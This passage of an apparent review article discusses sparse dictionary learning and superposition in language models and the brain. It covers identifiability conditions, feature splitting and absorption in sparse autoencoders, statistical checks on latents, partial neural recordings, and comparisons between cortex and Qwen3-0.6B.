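Comparing latents is only as good as the dictionary that produced them. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, ask when the data allow only one answer. The order, sign and scale of the directions are always arbitrary. Apart from those, the dictionary is unique under three conditions:

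1. Every activation vector is a sum of at most $k$ feature directions.
2. No two different sets of feature values, each with at most $k$ active features, produce the same vector.
3. The data contain enough examples of enough different combinations.

Any dictionary of the right size must then contain the true directions if it reconstructs every data point exactly, using at most $k$ entries for each.

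The case of two active features shows why. The activation vector lies in the plane spanned by their directions. The plane for A and B crosses the plane for A and C along the direction of A, so a feature's direction can be found from combinations that share it. But in three dimensions, the plane for A and B also crosses the plane for C and D, along a line that isn't a feature. The second condition rules this out and requires at least four dimensions, or $2k$ in general.

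The third condition is hard to guarantee. With 10,000 features and ten active at once, there are about 3 × 10³³ possible combinations, so no dataset could include them all. With real data, a tiny fraction of these may be enough, but proving that requires further assumptions about how the features occur.

The size of the dictionary matters too. A dictionary with one entry for every activation vector in the data could rebuild each vector exactly with one active entry, yet contain none of the true directions. Researchers who fit an autoencoder to a language model don't know the right size. Their autoencoders also don't rebuild the activity exactly, and training minimises a penalty that can favour the wrong directions. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis by Cui and colleagues in which even the best possible autoencoder recovers the true features only when they are extremely sparse.

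### Splitting, absorption and different seeds

Splitting occurs when several latents divide up one feature. Makelov and colleagues generated points in 100 dimensions from just two clusters. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower training loss than the best two-latent dictionary for every penalty weight up to about 7. Splitting can therefore lower the loss even when the data have no finer structure. In GPT-2 small, they found a yes-or-no property of word order split among at least ten latents. Each latent responded to a small set of prompts with no obvious theme, and the sets hardly overlapped.

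Absorption causes a latent that otherwise seems correct to stay inactive on some inputs that have its feature. Suppose "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" have directions at right angles. A dictionary with these two directions represents *short* by activating both latents with a value of 1, for a total penalty of 2. Another dictionary could replace the second direction with the sum of both, scaled to length one. This latent alone can reconstruct *short* equally well with a value of 1.41, which lowers the penalty. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which the "starts with S" latent does not activate on *short*.

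Chanin and colleagues found this in Gemma 2 2B. As Shi and colleagues describe it, one latent identified words starting with S fairly well but did not respond to *short*, while another latent did. Removing the second latent reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits (the scores a model converts into probabilities). Removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5.

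Across many dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 35% and rose with the number of latents. An inactive latent is therefore weak evidence that its feature is absent, which is a problem for anyone using latents to detect dangerous content.

Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activity on its own. In one comparison, they cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 while explaining two percentage points less of the variance. But the tests covered only first letters, and these autoencoders had no advantage on board games where researchers knew the true properties. Using fewer latents doesn't solve the problem, since small dictionaries tend to merge correlated features.

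Two dictionaries can also differ because their training started from different random weights, or seeds. Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries with 3,072 latents each and found that 94% of the latents in the first had a counterpart in the second with an overlap of at least 0.7. That is far above chance, but an overlap of 0.7 still allows an angle of about 45 degrees between matched latents.

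The training objective also affects stability. According to Shi and colleagues, dictionaries trained only to preserve a model's output learned different latents with each seed, while those that also had to reproduce later activity were stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that reappeared across seeds carried most of the useful signal. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare details of spelling or format, but together they occupied similar subspaces each time, so a subspace can be reproducible even when the individual directions inside it are not.

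Leask's group also tested whether latents are basic units. They fitted a second, smaller dictionary to the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. Using about four entries per direction, the second dictionary explained 55% of the variance, which suggests that many latents are combinations. But the training penalty alone could produce such combinations, so the result doesn't establish which units the model uses.

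### Checking the latents

*From superposition to sparse codes* combines three lines of work into a framework for recovering features. The first step is an argument from identifiability theory that a trained network's activity is a linear function of the underlying features. The second separates those features with sparse coding, and the third measures how interpretable the results are. Shi and colleagues point out that the theorem behind the first step assumes the activity has as many dimensions as there are features, which excludes superposition, where features outnumber dimensions. A weakness of the third step is that random directions and partly random dictionaries can also look interpretable.

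Large dictionaries also produce many false positives. If someone tests 32,768 latents for a link with positive or negative film reviews at the usual 5% level, about 1,640 will pass even if none has any connection. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applies a method that controls the expected share of discoveries that are false. It creates a fake copy, or knockoff, of each latent, with the same correlations to the other latents but no additional information about the reviews. A single classifier then receives all the real and fake latents. A real latent counts as a discovery if its weight exceeds its copy's by a large enough margin. The number of copies whose weights exceed their real latents' by the same margin is used to estimate the number of false discoveries.

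Among the 512 most active latents in one layer of Pythia-70M, 129 passed with a target false discovery rate of 10%. At most 11 copies can have won by the same margin, because a twelfth would have pushed the estimated rate above 10%. The method limits false discoveries but not missed ones, so the paper's conclusion that the other 75% of the latents carry no relevant signal doesn't follow. The method also tests whether a latent adds information beyond all the others, so if ten latents split one sentiment feature and often respond together, each may look redundant.

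The guarantee also depends on realistic copies. Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-curve model, which is a poor fit for latents that are never negative and often exactly zero. A latent that represents French well could still fail a test about film reviews, so the method is a sensible way to filter latents by their association with a label, but it doesn't test whether they are real.

### Recording only some of the neurons

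Researchers can record every neuron in a layer of a language model, but a recording from a brain area usually includes only a few hundred neurons out of millions, so it captures a small fraction of the entries in each feature direction.

This loss does little harm if every feature affects many neurons in an irregular way. The recorded parts of the features' directions then resemble random directions in a smaller space, and the results on capacity apply with the number of recorded neurons in place of the number of dimensions. With 10,000 features, ten active at once, no noise and known directions, basis pursuit would need only about 100 recorded neurons, however many the area contains. A thresholded weighted sum would need about 1,000 to make false alarms rare. The conditions for a unique dictionary also carry over, but apply to the recorded parts of the directions. Ten active features would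 require at least 20 recorded neurons, and many more with noise.

Sparse codes are much harder to sample. If each feature activates half a percent of the neurons, as may be the case for concept cells, a recording of 200 neurons has a 37% chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of missing a particular feature entirely. No readout can recover a feature that doesn't affect any recorded neuron. If every feature had its own neuron in an area with a million neurons, the same recording would miss nearly all the features.

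Features can overlap in a recording simply because it includes too few neurons, as in the earlier example of an area with 1,000 perpendicular features. This overlap also lowers similarity scores. If two laboratories each recorded a different set of 200 neurons from that area, their RSA similarity would be only about 0.17, by the formula for random directions. With 800 neurons each, it would be 0.44. If the experiment varied only ten features, 200 neurons each would be enough for a score of 0.95. Neuroscientists can measure how far recording too few neurons lowers the score by comparing two halves of one recording, where the features are certainly the same.

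### From "decodable" to "used in the way described"

All of these methods can produce a sentence like "the model represents French", but the claims behind it differ in strength. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels, which look like this for French text in a language model:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The layer contains information about French | Some readout predicts French better than a guess that ignores the activity |
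| A readout can recover the feature accurately | A stated kind of readout reaches a stated accuracy on new text |
| This is the feature's direction | The data allow only one answer, or the method finds the known directions in a realistic test |
| The dictionary preserves what the model needs | The model behaves the same when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the layer's activity |
| The model uses the feature | Changing the feature changes the output through the proposed pathway |
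| The model uses it in the way described | The description predicts the effects of new changes, both inside the model and on its output |

Evidence for a later claim doesn't always establish the earlier ones, so the levels are not a strict sequence. One reason is that directions overlap. Pushing the activity along the recipe direction by 1 also raises the reading for French by 0.8, so the model might produce more French even though nobody has found the French direction. A successful edit is therefore more convincing if edits along other directions with a similar overlap have less effect.

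Finding the right direction doesn't guarantee control over the feature either. In a toy model with known features, Bal (2026) counted cases where a dictionary contained a feature's direction but the matching latent stayed inactive whenever the feature was present. This happened for two of 22 closely matched features in a well-trained dictionary and for as many as 17 in a degraded one. Switching off an inactive latent has no effect, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the feature.

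Reconstructing a network's activity accurately differs from preserving its behavior, because activity can vary a lot along directions that barely affect the output. Braun and colleagues found a dictionary that used 593 latents for one such direction. Replacing the activity along it with activity from other inputs barely changed the model's output, except at the first token. A dictionary trained to preserve both the model's output and its activity in later layers used only two latents for the same direction.

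Few results reach the last level. Marks and colleagues traced how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 latents accounted for most of this behavior, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. But the circuits that the team interpreted in words were smaller and accounted for only about a fifth of the behavior. The model also broke down when they removed the activity that the dictionaries had failed to rebuild. In a larger study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic estimated that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but they based this estimate on their own judgement of the explanations and described it as hard to quantify.

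## How alike are superposition in brains and in language models?

The interference formula applies to both firing rates and a language model's activations, because it only requires features to add up as vectors. But a system's need for superposition, and the drawbacks of using it, depend on what the system is built from. The table compares the human cortex with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model that Alibaba released in 2025. The model's layers pass information through a residual stream, a vector to which each layer adds its output.

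| | Human cortex | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension | One neuron's firing rate over a chosen period | One entry of the residual stream |
| Number of dimensions | At most about 16 billion | 1,024 |
| Noise | The same stimulus produces different spike counts each time | The same text produces the same activations, apart from rounding |
| Sign and cost | Rates cannot be negative, and spikes use energy | Entries can be negative, and large ones cost no more than small ones |
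| Special axes | Neurons have their own thresholds | None built in, but training creates weak ones |
| Readers | Neurons with a few thousand inputs each | Later layers, which read all 1,024 entries |

### Sixteen billion neurons and 1,024 entries

The first two rows make the systems look more different than they are. A layer is more like one cortical area than the whole cortex. One area, V1, still has more than 100 million neurons, according to figures from Beyeler and colleagues, but no single neuron receives input from a whole area. A cortical neuron receives input through several thousand synapses, so it can use at most several thousand dimensions. That is about the width of the residual stream in a large language model, which has 7,168 entries in Kimi K2, an open model from 2025.

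Because of this limit, spreading features over many neurons could help the cortex even if it has neurons to spare. Suppose an area represents 20,000 features, and a neuron elsewhere receives 5,000 inputs from it. If each neuron in the area responded to only one feature, the receiving neuron could detect at most a quarter of them. If every feature affected many neurons in an irregular pattern, the receiving neuron could learn to detect any of them, and the features' directions within its 5,000 inputs would typically overlap by only about 0.014. Real neurons don't receive random inputs, though, and few need access to every feature, so this is a possible benefit rather than evidence that the cortex works this way.

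The readers also differ in what they can compute. A model's later layers can give any entry a positive or negative weight. Long-range connections in the cortex mostly excite their targets, so a readout that subtracts some inputs has to route them through local inhibitory neurons. But cortical neurons can inhibit one another repeatedly, whereas a model layer processes its input in a single pass. This repeated inhibition might let the neurons settle on a sparse explanation of their input, somewhat as basis pursuit does.

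### Why neuron count and usable dimension differ

Neurons whose activity rises and falls together don't use all the dimensions available to them. In 2019, Stringer and colleagues measured how many dimensions activity in mouse V1 uses. They recorded about 10,000 neurons while mice viewed 2,800 natural images, then applied principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which activity varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Their version counts only variance that recurs when the same images are shown again, which excludes most noise.

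The variance of the $n$-th component fell roughly as $1/n$. If it fell exactly that way over 2,800 components, the first ten would contain 34% of the variance, the first 100 would contain 61% and the first 1,000 would contain 88%, with no natural cutoff for how many components to count. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a similar decline in macaque V1, although its dataset has only 166 neurons.

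The rate at which variance declines across components reflects a compromise between robustness and using every dimension. A code with no redundancy would spread its variance evenly over all components, but a tiny change in the image could then change the activity completely. A code whose variance falls very quickly is robust but barely uses most of its dimensions. *The fractal brain* places the mouse data between these extremes, as a smooth but partly redundant code.

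*Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reanalysed the same recordings and estimated their dimension at about 150. This agreed with the participation ratio, a common measure that divides the square of the components' total variance by the sum of their squared variances. Ten components with equal variance give a ratio of 10. For random subsets of 32 images, the estimated dimension was only about 15. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how varied the stimuli are, so 150 is not the capacity of mouse V1.

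A population of 10,000 neurons with only 150 usable dimensions doesn't necessarily pack its features. For example, if 2,800 uncorrelated features each have their own neuron and their variances fall as $1/n$, their participation ratio is about 44. Dividing features by dimensions then gives more than 60 features per dimension, even though no two features overlap. The result is this high because the participation ratio gives little weight to dimensions with small variance, while the feature count weights every feature equally.

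The claim that the cortex represents more features than it has dimensions is therefore incomplete without saying what counts as a dimension. If each neuron counts as one, the whole cortex would need to represent billions of features for the claim to be true. If the participation ratio is used instead, even a code without superposition can satisfy the claim. A fairer count would include only dimensions along which a readout could detect changes despite the noise, and only features that meet the same standard. The problem is milder in a language model because a later layer can amplify a small component without amplifying much noise, so the width of the residual stream is a reasonable count.

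Some neuroscientists think the visual system represents visual information in fewer dimensions at each stage, until only a small subspace drives behaviour. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* describes this view and argues for looking beyond the leading dimensions. Even if this view is right, a later area with fewer dimensions may just represent fewer features.

### Noise and negative values

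If a neuron fires randomly, with an average of five spikes in response to a stimulus, its standard deviation is about 2.2 spikes, or 45% of the average. Averaging 80 such neurons with independent noise reduces this error to 5%. In groups of 80, V1's 100 million neurons would form about 1.25 million channels with that accuracy. If the noise of every pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.1, the error stays above 14% no matter how many neurons are averaged.

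Many cortical neurons may therefore repeat a measurement instead of adding room for new features. This doesn't exclude superposition, because each of the 80 neurons could also help represent other features, but the resulting interference would add to the existing noise. A language model has almost no such noise. Rounding in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changes each activation by at most about 0.4%, so interference can take up nearly all of the error that the model tolerates.

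Negative values matter because the toy models often put two rare features at opposite ends of one axis. A residual stream can do this without any extra activity, but a neuron has to fire steadily when neither feature is present. Suppose a neuron rests at 10 spikes per second, rises to 20 for feature A and falls silent for feature B, and each feature is present 5% of the time. It then averages 10 spikes per second. Two separate neurons that rest at zero and fire 10 spikes per second for their own feature average one spike per second between them. Rarity therefore makes this kind of sharing accurate, but it also makes it wasteful for a neuron, because most of the spikes occur when neither feature is present.

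The dual-feature neurons that Karantzas and colleagues found in V1 and V4 seem to have this drawback, perhaps because their resting activity has other uses. Karantzas and colleagues also note that the image model DINO has axes with opposite meanings at the two ends. These axes are directions over many units, whereas in the visual cortex single neurons have them.

### Are single neurons special axes?

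Nothing in the design of a residual stream favours its individual entries. If we rotated everything that the layers write to the stream and undid the rotation wherever they read from it, the model would produce the same output, apart from some details of normalisation. A threshold on each neuron breaks this symmetry. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Elhage and colleagues say that a layer has a privileged basis when its design encourages features to line up with single units, and they usually reserve the word "neuron" for units in such a layer.

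Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found that the tuning of single units recurs from one system to another rather than being arbitrary, both in the sensory cortex and in artificial networks for vision and hearing. Two papers explain this by the constraints on the network. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that hard tasks have few good solutions, so networks that solve the same task develop similar units. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* proposes that privileged axes improve performance once activation functions have broken the rotational symmetry. It notes that image networks develop units for particular categories without any information that faces or food matter to people.

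Neither explanation obviously covers the residual stream. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether the stream's axes are special in 12 language models, including Qwen3-0.6B. They matched each unit of a target system with the most strongly correlated entry of a model's residual stream, then measured the correlation on new sentences. They repeated the procedure after rotating the stream at random. Rotation preserves every distance and overlap between vectors but turns each entry into a mixture of the original entries, so the correlations should stay the same if the original axes are arbitrary.

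The scores fell slightly but consistently. When other language models were the targets, the average correlation dropped from 0.27 to 0.25, with a drop for every pair of models. With fMRI responses to sentences, it dropped from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. A rotation chosen to maximise the match did better than the original axes in every comparison, and much better for models and linguistic features. By contrast, the original axes of the sensory cortex and of vision networks score much closer to the best rotation.

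Training seems to create most of this preference. In Pythia models, the gap between original and rotated axes was about 0.003 before training, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end. De Varda and colleagues suspect the cause is Adam, a common training method that scales each weight's update separately and so treats the original axes differently from rotated ones. The brain comparison is weaker evidence, because a correlation of 0.065 corresponds to less than half a percent of the variance and fMRI can't reveal special axes at the level of single cells.

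Rotation doesn't change how much features overlap, so special axes don't determine whether they do. They do affect how many connections a readout needs. The team found that linear readouts of linguistic properties relied on fewer units along the original axes than after rotation, and suggested that this might limit interference, though they didn't test it. Using fewer units can't by itself limit interference between fixed features, because rotating the features and the readout weights together leaves every reading unchanged. Sparse readouts would still be useful to a cortical neuron with a limited number of synapses, whereas a unit in Qwen3-0.6B already has a connection to every entry of its input.

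### One phenomenon or two?

Black and colleagues treat polysemanticity and mixed selectivity as two names for the same thing. The best argument for this is that thresholds can separate mixed signals whether the neurons are biological or artificial. In their example, neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, while neuron B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later neuron that fires only when both are active can detect car wheels, although neither A nor B can identify them on its own.

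Mixed selectivity and polysemanticity both describe the responses of single neurons, which aren't enough to determine whether features overlap. The terms also cover different cases. Mixed selectivity includes responses to related variables, such as an object and the rule for dealing with it, which wouldn't usually be called polysemantic. Some later papers blur this difference. Klindt and colleagues (2023), for example, define mixed selectivity as the representation of multiple unrelated features, which makes the two terms equivalent.

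Klindt's group makes a stronger claim about the code itself, that brains plausibly use superposition as artificial networks do. They reason that natural images contain more interpretable features than a given network has neurons, so any network that has to represent them faces the same shortage of neurons. The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on the details of brains or artificial networks. In the published version of their framework, *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026), Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues extend this reasoning to questions about neural coding in biology.

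The case for superposition in the brain is weakest on whether V1 has too few neurons for the features it represents. The early layer that the group studied most closely had 256 neurons, whereas V1 has more than 100 million. Natural images might contain more than 100 million features, but establishing a shortage would require defining a feature and showing that noise, limited connections or the activity's usable dimension restricts how many V1 can represent. The group's brain experiment doesn't establish this, since clusters can be easier to interpret than neurons even when no features overlap.

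Shi and colleagues want to keep the two ideas separate unless the comparison specifies the statistics of the features, the permitted readout and the task. They point out that Orhan and Ma, who found mixing harmful, gave every variable a value on every trial and considered only unbiased or linear estimates. Toy models of superposition use rare features and a threshold. In the first section's example of two features on one axis, the code with a threshold has an $R^2$ of 0.95 when each feature is present 5% of the time, but 0 when each is present half of the time, even though the directions and the readout are the same. The task matters too, because mixing can help a readout classify combinations of variables while making each variable harder to recover.

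This standard is hard to meet, however, because nobody knows every feature that a cortical area represents or how its targets read those features out. Someone who insists on matching all three conditions could reject any comparison between a brain and a model. A more practical approach is to change one condition at a time, for example by training an artificial network on a monkey's task with the same stimulus frequencies. Of the three positions, this one is the easiest to defend, mostly because it is the weakest claim, leaving open whether brains use superposition.

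### What carries over

The mathematics of overlap carries over best between language models and brains. The minimum overlap for a given number of directions is a property of vectors, so it holds for neurons whenever features combine by addition. In some brain responses they don't, as when the response to two objects is close to the average of the responses to each. Adding a second object then also weakens the signal from the first, and the interference formula needs a correction. Capacity estimates carry over less well, because noise, correlations and limited connections all change how many features a decoder can recover.

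In both neuroscience and machine learning, similarity scores can miss shared features, because two systems can arrange the same features differently. The scores can also overstate similarity. *Representation biases* (2025) warns that networks tend to represent easy features more strongly than hard ones, so two systems can look alike while sharing only the easy ones. If two networks each devote 90% of their variance to the same simple feature and 10% to a complex feature unrelated to the other network's, linear CKA gives them a similarity of 0.99. A high score between a language model and the brain is therefore weak evidence that they share a code or a computation.

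Sparse autoencoders can be used on neural recordings as well as language models, but they have similar problems in both. Heap and colleagues showed that latents from language models with random weights can be easy to interpret, and latents fitted to neurons could likewise reflect the images more than the brain. Researchers can't randomize the synapses in a monkey's cortex as a control, but they could pass the same images through a random artificial network, add noise like that of the recorded neurons, and fit the same autoencoder.

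The pairs, triangles and pentagons of the toy models are less likely to appear in the brain in the same form, because they rely on values that can freely be negative. The relation between a language model's width and its loss can't yet be applied to the brain, because it concerns an output layer with a known list of tokens, and no brain area has a comparable list.

The generalisation test that Bernardi and colleagues used in monkeys works equally well on a language model, because it needs only labelled conditions and a linear readout. Researchers could train a probe to detect French in recipes and test it on legal texts, which would show whether the direction it found is specific to one kind of text. The next step, changing the activity along that direction, is easier in a language model than in a brain, because researchers can run the same text again without noise and observe every unit.
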